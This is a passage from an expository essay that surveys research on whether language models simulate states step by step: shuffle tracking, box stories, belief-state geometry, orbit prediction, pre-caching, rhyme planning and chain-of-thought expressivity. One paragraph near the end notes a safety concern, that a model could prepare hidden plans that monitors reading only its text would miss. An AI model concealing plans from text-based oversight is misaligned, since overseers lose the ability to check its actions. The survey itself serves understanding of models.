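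Both versions were accurate up to about the length of the training sequences and then failed quite suddenly. The models that used the shortcut tended to fail earlier, and they still got the parity right at lengths where they got the arrangement wrong. Someone watching the cups who missed one swap would get the parity wrong, because a missed swap always changes it. The errors are therefore further evidence that these models were not tracking the swaps one by one.

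Li and colleagues report that Liu, Ash and others described the grouping method in a 2023 paper on "shortcuts to automata", before anyone had found it in language models trained on shuffles. They used it to show what such networks could compute with few layers. An automaton is a machine that moves between a limited number of states as it reads symbols. The evidence that models use the grouping method is good but incomplete. Li and colleagues warn that their tests check for signs that the algorithms must produce, but that other mechanisms could also produce.

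This computation is not a simulation in the sense used here, although Li says in MIT's *The unique, mathematical shortcuts language models use to predict dynamic scenarios* (2025) that these models "perform simulation by associative scan". The computation has a target, the cups, and its final result maps correctly onto them, but its layers don't correspond to moments. The order after two swaps is available after one round, the orders after three and four swaps after two rounds, and the orders after five, six, seven and eight swaps after three. The right shift that stands for swaps 5 and 6 describes what those swaps would do to any arrangement of the cups, not how the cups are arranged at any moment.

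A model that uses the associative algorithm gets from the swaps to the right answer without going through the states in between. If someone moves the real cups between the seventh swap and the eighth, the final order changes. But the model combines the arrangement after swap 4 with the joint effect of swaps 5 to 8, so changing the arrangement it has stored for swap 7 would not change its final answer.

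### Stories about boxes

The shuffling experiments trained models on one artificial task. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied existing models reading short stories in plain English. Each story describes the contents of seven boxes, then has someone put objects in, take them out or move them, and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

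If the model kept a running record of the boxes' contents, its hidden state just before the answer should show where every object is. Tang and colleagues trained probes to read these locations from the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama model. For objects mentioned in the story, the probes found the right location less than 30% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. Other probes, trained only to detect whether an object was in the box in question, were right almost 90% of the time. The model had worked out the contents of one box, apparently only when the question required it.

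The model did not go through that box's history in order either. If it had, earlier contents would have been readable in earlier layers and later contents in later ones. Instead, earlier and final contents were most readable at around the same layers, which suggests that the model collects all the relevant mentions in parallel. Tang and colleagues suspect that this works because the stories name every object, so the answer is always a word the model can copy from the text.

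Removing an object makes copying harder, because the name is still in the text. The models deal with this by attaching a kind of tag to the object's name, which makes the name less likely in the answer. The tag applies to the object but not to a particular box. In the usual test stories this causes no errors, because each object appears only once. Tang and colleagues used it to predict errors in new stories, then measured how often CodeLlama and the larger Llama 3.1 70B made them:

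| New story | Expected error | CodeLlama 13B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tries to remove a hat from a box that doesn't contain it | The hat also disappears from its real box | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each contain a pill, and someone removes one pill | The other pill disappears too | 56% | 27% |
| Someone removes a peach and puts it into another box | The peach stays missing | 62% | 1% |

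Erasing the tag from the hidden states restored the second pill in nearly three quarters of the failures, which is strong evidence that the tag had caused them. Someone who pictured the boxes would be unlikely to lose a second pill this way. These models answer many of the ordinary stories correctly, but not by simulating boxes. The larger model's 1% for the peach shows that at least one of the errors can be avoided.

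Some changes are much easier to handle in this way than others. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts them into four kinds, using variables in a computer program:

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| Set a value once | let x = 4 |
| Replace it with a new value | x = 2 |
| Change it by an amount that depends on nothing else | x = x + 5 |
| Swap it with another variable | x, y = y, x |

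If a program only replaces values, the last line that sets x is enough to find its value. If the program swaps variables, the value of x may have started in y and passed through several others, so many earlier lines can matter. Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and two versions of GPT-6 did well when values were only set or replaced. On programs with increments or swaps, their accuracy fell to chance as the programs grew to between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. These results measure only the behavior of the finished systems, so they don't show what the systems do internally.

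The same study also trained small networks from scratch. Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, did not fully learn to handle swaps, even at the lengths they had trained on. Recurrent networks, which carry a stored state from token to token and update it at each one, did learn them. One recurrent version stayed accurate on sequences about ten times longer than those it had trained on. Architectures that update a state in order seem to have an advantage when the order matters.

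### Representing a situation without replaying it

A model can represent the current state of a situation without having worked through the earlier states, much as a photograph of a chessboard shows the position but not the moves that led to it. The evidence that models represent situations is much stronger than the evidence that they work through the earlier states in order.

The best-known example comes from Othello, a game in which two players place pieces on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's pieces. In 2022, Kenneth Li and others trained a model on lists of moves, without showing it a board. Tang and colleagues describe how probes could still read the state of the board from the model's hidden states. How well this works depends on how one describes the board. Nanda and others got different results when they probed for the colour of a piece than when they probed for whether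 it belonged to the player whose turn it was.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested how networks like this use the board when they learn a new task. They trained one further to output the whole board after a series of moves. It often got some of the pieces wrong, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The network had recovered "enough of" the board to predict legal moves, which was all it needed to do in pretraining.

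Vafa and colleagues also tested a much simpler world, a walk along a line of up to five positions. Each token is a step left, a step right or a pause, and the networks learned to continue such walks without ever stepping off the end. They then gave the networks a few examples of new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the current position. A network that relies on position should treat any two walks that end in the same place alike. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.48 for this and an older type of recurrent network scored 0.78. A low score shows that a network doesn't readily rely on position when it learns a new task, though the position may still be present in its hidden states.

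Often a text doesn't settle what the situation is, and the best a predictor can do is give each possibility a probability. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call such a set of probabilities a belief state. One of their examples is a machine that writes 0, then 1, then a random digit, and repeats this forever. The machine only has to keep track of which of the three it writes next. A reader who starts at an unknown point has more to work out:

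| Digits read | What comes next | Probability of a 0 |
|---|---|---|
| none | fixed 0, fixed 1 or random digit, equally likely | 1/2 |
| 0 | fixed 1 (2/3) or fixed 0 (1/3) | 1/3 |
| 1 | random digit (2/3) or fixed 0 (1/3) | 2/3 |
| 10 | fixed 0 or fixed 1, equally likely | 1/2 |
| 00 | fixed 1 | 0 |
| 01 | random digit | 1/2 |
| 11 | fixed 0 | 1 |

The machine has three states, but a predictor reading its output has seven belief states. The predictor may know exactly how the machine works and still have to find out which state the machine is in. This is a precise version of Yudkowsky's claim that prediction can be harder than production.

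Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of slightly more complicated machines. For one machine, the possible belief states form a fractal when plotted, and the same fractal appeared in the network's hidden states. It vanished when they paired the hidden states with the wrong belief states, so the method had not created it. Another machine has 36 belief states, many of which give the same probabilities for the next token. The network still represented these states differently. The distances between its hidden states closely matched the distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched the differences in next-token probabilities much less well (0.31). The extra information can help predict later tokens.

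The ideal reader updates the belief state after every token, starting from the previous belief state. A transformer with a single layer can't do this, because one layer leaves no time to pass a result from token to token. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what it does instead. Attention starts from the long-run average and adds a separate correction for each token:

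P(state) + Σₛ [P(state | token s) − P(state)]

Here P(state) is the probability that the machine is in a given hidden state before any token is read, and P(state | token s) is the probability that it is in that state now if token s were the only evidence. The corrections fade with distance. In one of the machines studied, each correction shrinks by a factor of 0.55 for every further token back, so a token three places back has 0.55³, or about 17%, of its original influence.

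This sum is not quite right, because it counts each token as if it were separate evidence. The rest of the layer then corrects the result to something very close to the ideal belief state. Piotrowski and colleagues predicted the attention weights and the shape of the intermediate result from theory, and both mostly matched the trained networks. The network thus reaches nearly the same belief state as a reader who updated after each token, but without computing the earlier belief states on the way. It is unknown whether large models do this with ordinary language, since they have many layers and language is far less tidy than these machines.

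### Planets with and without forces

Orbits are another good test, because two different calculations can give the same positions. One is to continue the ellipse that Johannes Kepler described, which has the Sun at one focus. The other is to compute the force that Isaac Newton found, which bends the planet's path at every moment, and move the planet forward a little at a time.

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). Then they trained it further to output the force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the two bodies and r is the distance between them. The transformer's force predictions were poor. When software searched for a formula that matched them, it found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems.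 One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on the distance. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a comparison network that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, argue that part of the problem was how the positions were turned into tokens. Each coordinate had 7,000 possible values, and the network started training with no information about which values were neighbours. Even after training, its map of space was only roughly right. Liu and colleagues therefore trained transformers on the coordinates themselves. They also added noise to the earlier positions during training, which kept small errors from sending the planet into the Sun in a rollout.

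They then varied how many earlier positions the network could use. With 100 positions, probes could read the shape of the ellipse from the hidden states almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the probes read the force better than the shape, with an R² of about 0.999 for the force. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. A longer history allows the network to fit the whole curve.

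The network with the longer history also predicted the orbit more accurately, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to an error in any one of them. In this case, at least, training for accuracy favoured the method that is less like a simulation. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would do better in unfamiliar situations. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also did not change the force values encoded in the network to see whether its predictions changed accordingly, so the probes show only that the network contained information about the forces.

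Even the network that represents forces moves the planet only one step per forward pass. Its hidden states contain something like the law of motion, but the simulation is in the list of positions that grows during a rollout, which agrees with the text reading.

### Whether the layers are steps

Each layer works on the output of the one before, so a forward pass does have an order of its own. Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, treat the number of the layer as a kind of time. They cut Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* into thousands of pieces of 50 tokens, ran them through a version of GPT-2 with 24 layers, and recorded the hidden state of the last token after every layer. The paths for different pieces ran close together. A simple equation described them well:

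x(t + τ) = M x(t) + w

Here x(t) is the hidden state after layer t, M is a rotation and stretching that is the same for every piece, and w is random noise. The variance of the noise grows by about 20% with each layer. A network with random weights did not follow this pattern, so the pattern results from training.

The network itself has no randomness, although the equation makes a forward pass look like a particle drifting through a fluid. The noise stands for whatever the equation leaves out, including the hidden states of the other 49 tokens, which attention uses at every layer. The last token's hidden state at one layer is therefore not enough to determine its hidden state at the next. The hidden states of all the tokens together do determine the next layer's, so in that sense a forward pass has a state and a transition rule, although the rule is different at each layer. But it has no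 target to simulate, because nothing in *Walden* or in Thoreau's life corresponds to a step such as layer 12.

The layers could still correspond to steps of something outside the model in some tasks. A model that tracked the cups one swap per layer would be running a simulation in the full sense, with layer 5 representing the moment after the fifth swap. Li and colleagues looked for this and didn't find it, but they mention research suggesting that some models answer multi-step questions in a similar way. To name the birthplace of a novel's author, a model might find the author in its earlier layers and the birthplace in later ones. However, these layers would correspond to steps of an inference rather than successive moments in time.

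The number of layers also limits what a forward pass could replay. A model uses the same layers to predict a word someone wrote without thinking as it does to predict one they chose after a week, which is one of Yudkowsky's reasons for thinking that predicting text is so hard. If each layer could advance a writer's thoughts by only one small step, a forward pass could replay no more steps than the model has layers. A model gets more steps when it writes out its reasoning, because each token it writes leads to another forward pass.

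None of these experiments examined the internals of a large model while it imitated a particular person, such as the angry customer, where the internal reading would matter most. On simpler tasks, where researchers knew exactly what to look for, the models had learned shortcuts that skipped the intermediate states.

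## How models prepare for words they have not yet written

A forward pass outputs probabilities for the next token only, but its computation can also help predict later tokens. Later positions read the hidden states of earlier ones, and training shapes what those states contain. The picture of one token per time step misses this because it suggests that each forward pass works only on its own token.

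### Why training reaches past the next token

In the earlier example, "So long and thanks for all the", the pretraining loss at "all" measures how well the network predicts "the", and attention at "all" draws on the hidden states at "thanks" and "for". If slightly different hidden states at "thanks" would make "the" more probable, training changes the weights to produce those states, even if they don't help predict "for".

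Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write this out by pretending that each position i has its own copy of the weights, θᵢ. If Lⱼ is the loss at position j, the direction in which training changes the weights depends on the sum

Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂Lⱼ/∂θᵢ

The terms with j = i improve a position's own prediction, and those with j > i make the position more useful to later positions. A text of 64 tokens has 64 terms of the first kind and 2,016 of the second, but we can't infer the size of the terms from these counts.

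It is easy to miss that a model's computation at one position can also help it predict later tokens. In *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, Barnes admits thinking for a while that everything at position n served to predict the nth token. One reader suggested that such models are short-sighted in what they do but not in what they perceive. Another added that a model can even lower its total loss by using only part of its capacity on the current token and the rest to prepare for later ones.

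That reader gave copying as an example. Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. At the second "Harry", the model can predict "Potter" by attending to a position that came right after an earlier "Harry". This works only if the position of the first "Potter" has stored which token came before it. That information is of little use for predicting what follows the first "Potter" but very useful for predicting the second "Potter".

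In pretraining, a model's outputs are still trained only to predict the next token, because favoring tokens that make later text easier to predict does not reduce the total loss. Suppose two continuations are equally likely, but the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40% because the first is easier to continue. Its average loss at this token rises from 0.693 to 0.714, and its loss on later tokens does not fall.

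### Preparation or by-product

Wu and colleagues distinguish two reasons why an early hidden state might help later. In "pre-caching", the network computes something at one position because it will be useful at later positions. In "breadcrumbs", the network computes something for the present token, and it happens to help later as well. For example, working out that a sentence is about a chicken helps to predict the next word and many words after it.

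To separate the two, they trained "myopic" networks with an algorithm that ignored every term with j > i. Later positions could still read the earlier hidden states, but training did not adjust those states to be more useful to later positions.

The first test used an artificial task in which preparation helps. At each step, a two-layer network receives a random number x. The correct output is sometimes x itself and sometimes the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The easiest method is to compute each sine when its number arrives and store it. Networks with ordinary training computed the sines in advance. When the correct output was always the sum, their error was 0.0074, while the myopic networks had an error of 1.26, no better than always answering zero. Networks with ordinary training also had much lower error when the sum was required only 1% of the time.

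Real text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained networks with the design of GPT-2 (124 million parameters) in four ways:

| Training | Average loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Only for the next token, but reading the stored states of a finished ordinary model | 3.26 |
| Without access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic network gets 1.93 of that, or 94%, without any deliberate preparation. The third row estimates how much preparation worsens next-token prediction. A network that can leave all the preparation to another model has a next-token loss only 0.02 lower. At this size, most of the help that early positions give to later ones seems to be a by-product of predicting the next token. Preparation mattered more in larger models, the largest of which had 2.8 billion parameters.

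Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a much larger gap. When they trained tiny networks on simple children's stories, the loss was 3.29 with myopic training and 2.53 with ordinary training. So network size can't be the only factor, although the two experiments used different texts and settings. Probes could recover parts of speech and other simple grammar about equally well from both kinds of network, so the myopic networks must have been missing something else.

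Rofin and colleagues also describe a third route, which they call circuit sharing. The network uses the same weights at every position, so a computation it learns because it is useful at some positions will also occur at positions where it isn't. This helps explain the Othello networks that got parts of the board wrong but still got the legal moves right. Squares that affect the next legal move get a direct training signal, while the others get a signal only from later moves and from shared weights. The networks represent these other squares less accurately, though still better than chance.

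Retraining a large model in this way would be too expensive, so the researchers examined a finished one, Google's Gemma 2 2B. They used software to split a hidden state into thousands of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. They then removed one feature at a time and compared how much the model's predictions changed for the next token and for later tokens. A feature whose removal mainly affects later tokens is a good candidate for preparation. They also trained a simple predictor to predict tokens several places ahead from a single hidden state, and checked which features it used.

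The predictor relied less on the prepared features than on ordinary ones. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that future tokens can be read from hidden states mostly because of breadcrumbs. That is a fair conclusion about average text, where few words need preparing long in advance. The result is weaker evidence about special cases such as computer code, and many of the features with the strongest later effects were related to code.

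Developers can also train a model to predict several tokens ahead. *LightMTP* (2026) measures the tradeoff as the loss in next-token accuracy divided by the gain in accuracy on later tokens. At the scale tested, training the model to anticipate more eventually made its next-token predictions worse. This fits the view that preparing for later tokens and predicting the next one compete for a network's limited capacity.

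### Why reading a future word is not finding a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object to calling a model a planner just because a probe can read a later word from its hidden states. A model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on needs no plan, yet a probe could predict many of its future tokens. They require two things for latent planning:

- Forward planning: the model has an internal representation of a later word or concept, and this representation causes the model to write it.
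- Backward planning: the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to it.

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows why the second condition is needed. A model may represent Austin as soon as it has read "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would have written "is" even without that representation, so the representation did not affect the words leading up to "Austin".

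Probes can also mislead when there are only a few candidates, because a probe that detects only the chosen one can predict the other by elimination. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) looked for signs that a model choosing a path through a small artificial world also represents the paths it doesn't choose. To rule out elimination, Sion built pairs of worlds with the same choice and the same candidates, and changed only which rejected path led onward. The probe was then right 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A different probe might have found the other paths, so this doesn't show that the model ignored them.

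In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) found information about correct answers that the model had not given. They compressed groups of hidden states into short codes and measured how much information the codes shared. In path-finding, this information extended well beyond the next token, but where only local grammar mattered, it was concentrated near the next token. Their measure can show that two sets of hidden states share information, but not that either one caused anything, and they say it doesn't measure planning directly.

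### The rabbit

The best-known evidence for a real plan comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and others (2025) gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming second line. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes two interventions by the researchers. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the last one also changed, because "like a starving" leads up to an animal and "a powerful" leads up to something else. When the researchers added a "green" feature, the model could end the line with "green", although it doesn't rhyme.

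This meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. The intervention worked only at the line break, which suggests the model had prepared the word there and read it later. Across 25 poems, the model ended the line with the added word 70% of the time. However, the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may have improvised, or their software may have missed the features. Outsiders can't repeat the experiment on this model because its weights are private.

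### An accountant and 985 couplets

Hanna and Ameisen instead tested open models, Alibaba's Qwen-3 family, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Their simplest task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so the model has to anticipate the noun to write "an" rather than "a".

All the models usually wrote "a" where it was right. The two smallest always wrote "a", even where "an" was right. Accuracy on "an" rose with size, but only the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of these cases right. Failing to find the later word can't fully explain these errors, because on a similar task, models below 14 billion parameters could work out that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog".

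The 14-billion-parameter model had features for "accountant" active before it wrote the article. Switching such features off made the models less likely to write "an", and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases where they had failed to write it. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so they have the beginnings of the same mechanism. Hanna and Ameisen found the same kind of features for "is 1" in the sentence about dogs. It is much less plausible that the model treats "is 1" as a single long word than that it does so with a phrase as common as "an accountant".

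Planning a rhyme means looking more than two tokens ahead. In one study, language models completed 985 couplets, and the largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. It usually began the second line with little preparation for the rhyme. Near the end of that line, attention retrieved the sound to rhyme with from the end of the first line.

The researchers then weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and added features for a different one. The largest model ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning. The words in between also changed, but they did not lead up to the new rhyme any better. When the researchers removed the last word and kept the intervention on, the model produced the new rhyme about as often after the original line as after the changed one. When they turned the intervention off, it went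 back to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, even after the changed line. They found signs of planning for short phrases such as "in the night", but not for whole lines.

Maar and colleagues reached a more optimistic conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's hidden states over first lines with one rhyme, subtracted the average for another rhyme, and added the difference to the hidden state at a single position. Without this change, Gemma 2 9B followed a first line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards rhymes with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

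The researchers tested whether the second line leads up to its rhyme by deleting the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model fill in that word again. Every model chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. In answers to questions, pushing a model from "eye" towards "heart" also shifted the preceding article from "an" to "a" in all 23 models. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is universal, even in small models.

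The two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Maar and colleagues tested whether a line makes its rhyme more likely than chance, while Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a changed line makes the new rhyme more likely than the original line did. A weak effect can pass the first test and fail the second. Some of the effect in the first test could come from the topic, since a line that is going to rhyme with "night" may already be about light and darkness. Artificially changing a model's hidden states can also reveal a connection that those states rarely activate strongly enough to matter on their own, which would explain why small models respond to the change but still write "a accountant".

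### What happens at the line break

If a model prepares its rhyme before it starts the second line of a couplet, the rhyme word may be detectable at the line break. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) used probes to look for it there in three families of open models. On ordinary text, the probes got worse the further ahead they had to predict, and at eight tokens they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. They did far better at predicting the rhyme word in couplets, which comes about eight tokens after the line break on average. In all three families, the rhyme signal was stronger in larger models.

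To find out whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui used activation patching between runs with different rhymes. In one example, the first line ended in "fright" in one run and in "fear" in the other. If the second line then rhymed with "fear", the replaced states had mattered. These are the shares of second lines that switched to the other rhyme when they replaced the states in all layers at once:

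| Model | Replaced at the last word of the first line | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

The first column is unsurprising, because replacing everything the model stored about "fright" is close to replacing the word itself. It shows that the rhyme depends on the word it has to rhyme with, but doesn't show when the model picks the rhyme. The second column tests the timing, and of the 14 models that Ma and Rui tried, only Gemma-3-27B clearly passed. The others had information about the rhyme at the line break but made almost no use of it.

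In Gemma-3-27B, the information moves from the last word to the line break partway through the layers. Replacing the state at the last word redirects the rhyme up to about layer 30, after which replacing the state at the line break redirects it instead, in up to 63% of cases for a single layer. Five attention heads (the parallel copies of the attention mechanism within a layer) account for about 90% of this effect. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of prompts, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 78%. But Maar and colleagues used far more lines and a different method, and they also found a strong effect at the line break in this model and in Gemma 2 9B.

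In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) gave Gemma 2 2B a poem that stopped just before its last word, suppressed the features for the expected rhyme and added one for "around". The probability of "around" stayed at about 0.00000005 at every position but the last, where it jumped to 0.457. That position comes immediately before the rhyme word, so the experiment shows the model choosing its next word rather than preparing a later one. Jacopin first described the position as the same kind of planning site as in Claude, then corrected the paper in July 2026 after further tests showed that the line break has no effect on the rhyme in the smaller models tested.

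*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) confirms this on a larger scale, with 8,640 lines written by small open models. Interventions at the line break almost completely determined the next token, but their effect was gone six words later and the rhyme did not change. The paper suggests that planning at the line break begins somewhere between 2.6 billion parameters and the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku. A single size threshold seems unlikely, though, because Gemma-3-27B plans at the line break and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B does not, so training or architecture must matter as well.

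### Whether the text or the cache is the state

If a model has already prepared "rabbit" at the line break, that preparation is stored in the key-value cache, so a full description of the system's state may seem to require the cache as well as the text so far.

For predicting the next token, the text is enough. With fixed weights, both the cache and the probabilities are functions of the text:

cache = f(text)

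next-token probabilities = g(text)

If the program rebuilt a deleted cache from the text, the features for "rabbit" would come back, and the text would continue with the same probabilities. So the text, unlike the hour on the clock, is enough to determine the probabilities of what comes next.

This also means that a model can't make a random choice without showing it in the text, because all the randomness in a rollout comes from drawing tokens, and the drawn tokens are in the text. In the game of twenty questions, for example, the hidden states can't contain an object that the model picked at random without writing it. They could contain an object that the conversation so far determines, but a model that used it would name the same object every time the user regenerated the reply.

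The visible text does not always determine the contents of the cache. When a text outgrows the context window, some programs might discard the oldest cache entries and keep the rest. The remaining entries still depend on the discarded tokens, which were visible when those entries were computed. A more important exception is an intervention of the kind Ma and Rui used. They changed the hidden states at the line break without changing the text, and Gemma-3-27B went on to write a different rhyme. Predicting the result of such a change requires the cache as well as the text.

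The function f also differs from model to model, even if g is the same. For example, two models might complete a couplet whose first line ends in "night" or "day" and whose second line is "We saw the" plus one more word. After "night", both models give "light" a probability of 0.8 and "kite" 0.2. After "day", both give "bay" 0.8 and "tray" 0.2.

The early model works out the rhymes at the line break and stores them there, and the last position only has to copy them. The late model stores nothing useful at the line break. When it reaches the last position, it looks back at "night" or "day" and works out the rhymes then. Now suppose someone takes a text with "night" and replaces the hidden states at the line break with those from a text with "day":

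| Model | Normal run after "night" | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Early | light 0.8, kite 0.2 | bay 0.8, tray 0.2 |
| Late | light 0.8, kite 0.2 | light 0.8, kite 0.2 |

Without the replacement, no prompt or number of samples would distinguish the two models, which have the same loss on every text. Gemma-3-27B and Llama 3.1 70B are a rough real example, although their probabilities differ. Both write rhyming couplets, but only Gemma depends on what it stored at the line break.

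Even a line that clearly leads up to its rhyme would not show which kind of model wrote it. A model could work out the likely rhyme again at every word, use it to choose that word, and never read its earlier result. On the text reading, the two kinds of model are the same simulator because they have the same states and the same transition rule. They differ only in how they compute each step and how much of the work they do in advance.

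Hanna and Ameisen see a safety risk in this, because a model could prepare for something its text doesn't yet show, and people who monitor only the text would miss it. They found little complex planning in Qwen-3, but the largest model they tested for it had 14 billion parameters and planned better than the smaller ones.

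## Written reasoning as steps of a computation

In computer science, one machine simulates another if it reproduces the other's run step by step. Researchers have proved that language models can do this if they write out intermediate steps before they answer. Many of today's models routinely write such steps, which are known as written reasoning or chain of thought. The proofs don't establish whether the steps a model ordinarily writes record how it reached its answer, and experiments on this question have had mixed results.

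### Why one forward pass runs out of steps

In a forward pass, a layer can perform independent operations in parallel, but an operation that needs another's result must happen in a later layer. The longest possible chain of dependent operations is the model's serial depth. In one forward pass, the number of layers sets this depth, regardless of input length. Models tracking shuffled cups shorten the chain by grouping neighbouring moves, but the limit remains because longer inputs still need more rounds of grouping.

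The key-value cache doesn't raise the limit either. Layer 10 can read layer 9's output from earlier positions, but layer 9 can never read layer 10's. Only the written token gets from the top of the network back to the first layer, where the next pass can continue the chain from that result. In a model with 80 layers, 100 written tokens allow a chain of up to 8,000 layers. Each token carries little information, at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of 128,000.

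Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, describe feeding each written step back into the network as resetting the depth to zero. They trained small transformers to work out the combined effect of several shuffles of five objects. Most networks without written steps were right about 20% of the time, no better than guessing one of five numbers. Networks that wrote down the result after each shuffle solved the task with only a few layers. Another group received the same intermediate results as training targets but could not feed them back into the context. It did worse than the group that wrote them, so the extra information in training can't explain the benefit.

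According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place the problems that transformers can solve without written reasoning in a class called TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve at any input length, if some of their gates can take a majority vote. Combining shuffles of five objects lies outside TC⁰ if a widely believed conjecture is true.

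### One token for each step

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved that for every automaton with a limited number of states, or finite-state machine, there is a transformer that simulates it by writing one token per step. One of the simplest of these machines keeps track of parity, here whether the number of 1s so far is odd (state 1) or even (state 0). It starts in state 0, switches state when it reads a 1 and stays put when it reads a 0. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1 it runs like this:

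| Step | Digit read | State before | State written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The transformer writes the next state using the last state, which is the token that has just entered the network, and the next unread digit. To find that digit, the network counts the states it has written and uses attention to look up the input digit at the matching position. After the final state, it writes one more token to accept or reject the input, so an input of n digits takes n + 1 tokens.

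In this case, each token is a time step of the simulated machine. If the translation τ keeps only the last state written and the unread digits, adding a token and then translating always gives the same result as translating first and then letting the parity machine take one step.

The transformer also matches the parity machine when its written states are edited. Suppose someone changes the third written state from 0 to 1 before the transformer writes the fourth. The parity machine would go from state 1 to state 0 on reading the last digit, and the transformer also writes 0. A different network might ignore the written states and count the 1s in the input again at every step. It would also write 1, 1, 0, 1 in a normal run, but it would still write 1 at the end after the edit. Editing the text is enough to tell these two networks apart because the text contains the intermediate result, whereas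 telling apart the two models that completed couplets required access to their hidden states.

### From finite-state machines to any program

A second theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal covers Turing machines, idealised computers that move along a tape of unlimited length, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Again the transformer writes one token per step, which records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. The tape never appears in the text, so the transformer uses attention to retrieve the symbol at the current position from the most recent token that records a write there. The last token is therefore not enough to serve as the simulation's state, because the machine's configuration depends on the whole list of changes.

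The proofs assume an idealised network with "saturated" attention, which averages equally over the best-matching positions and ignores the others, while softmax gives every position some weight. Numerical precision must grow with the logarithm of the text's length, and the layers need a slightly more flexible form of normalisation, the step that rescales hidden states. For Turing machines, the proofs also require each position to attend only to earlier positions and not to itself.

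How much a transformer can do then depends on how much it writes:

| Tokens written for an input of n tokens | What transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only problems that need memory proportional to log n or less |
| About n | Every problem that a finite-state machine can solve, but none that needs memory growing faster than n |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve in a time that is a fixed power of n |

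Li and colleagues proved that a transformer that writes T tokens can compute anything that a circuit with T logic gates can, with each token giving the output of one gate. Their network has a fixed number of layers and fixed precision, like real hardware, but its hidden states must get slowly larger as the input gets longer. They also allow a different network for each input length, with the circuit's wiring diagram stored in the numbers that mark each position.

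Even small increases in length matter in principle. Let CoT(r) be the problems that transformers can solve with at most a fixed multiple of r written tokens. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved, under assumptions close to those of Merrill and Sabharwal, that

CoT(r) ⊊ CoT(r^(1+ε))

for any reasonable r of at least n and any ε above zero. So some problems are solvable with about n^1.1 tokens but not with any fixed multiple of n. The proof is indirect and doesn't point to a practical problem of this kind. For lower limits on particular problems, there is *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* by Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), which assumes a simplified form of attention.

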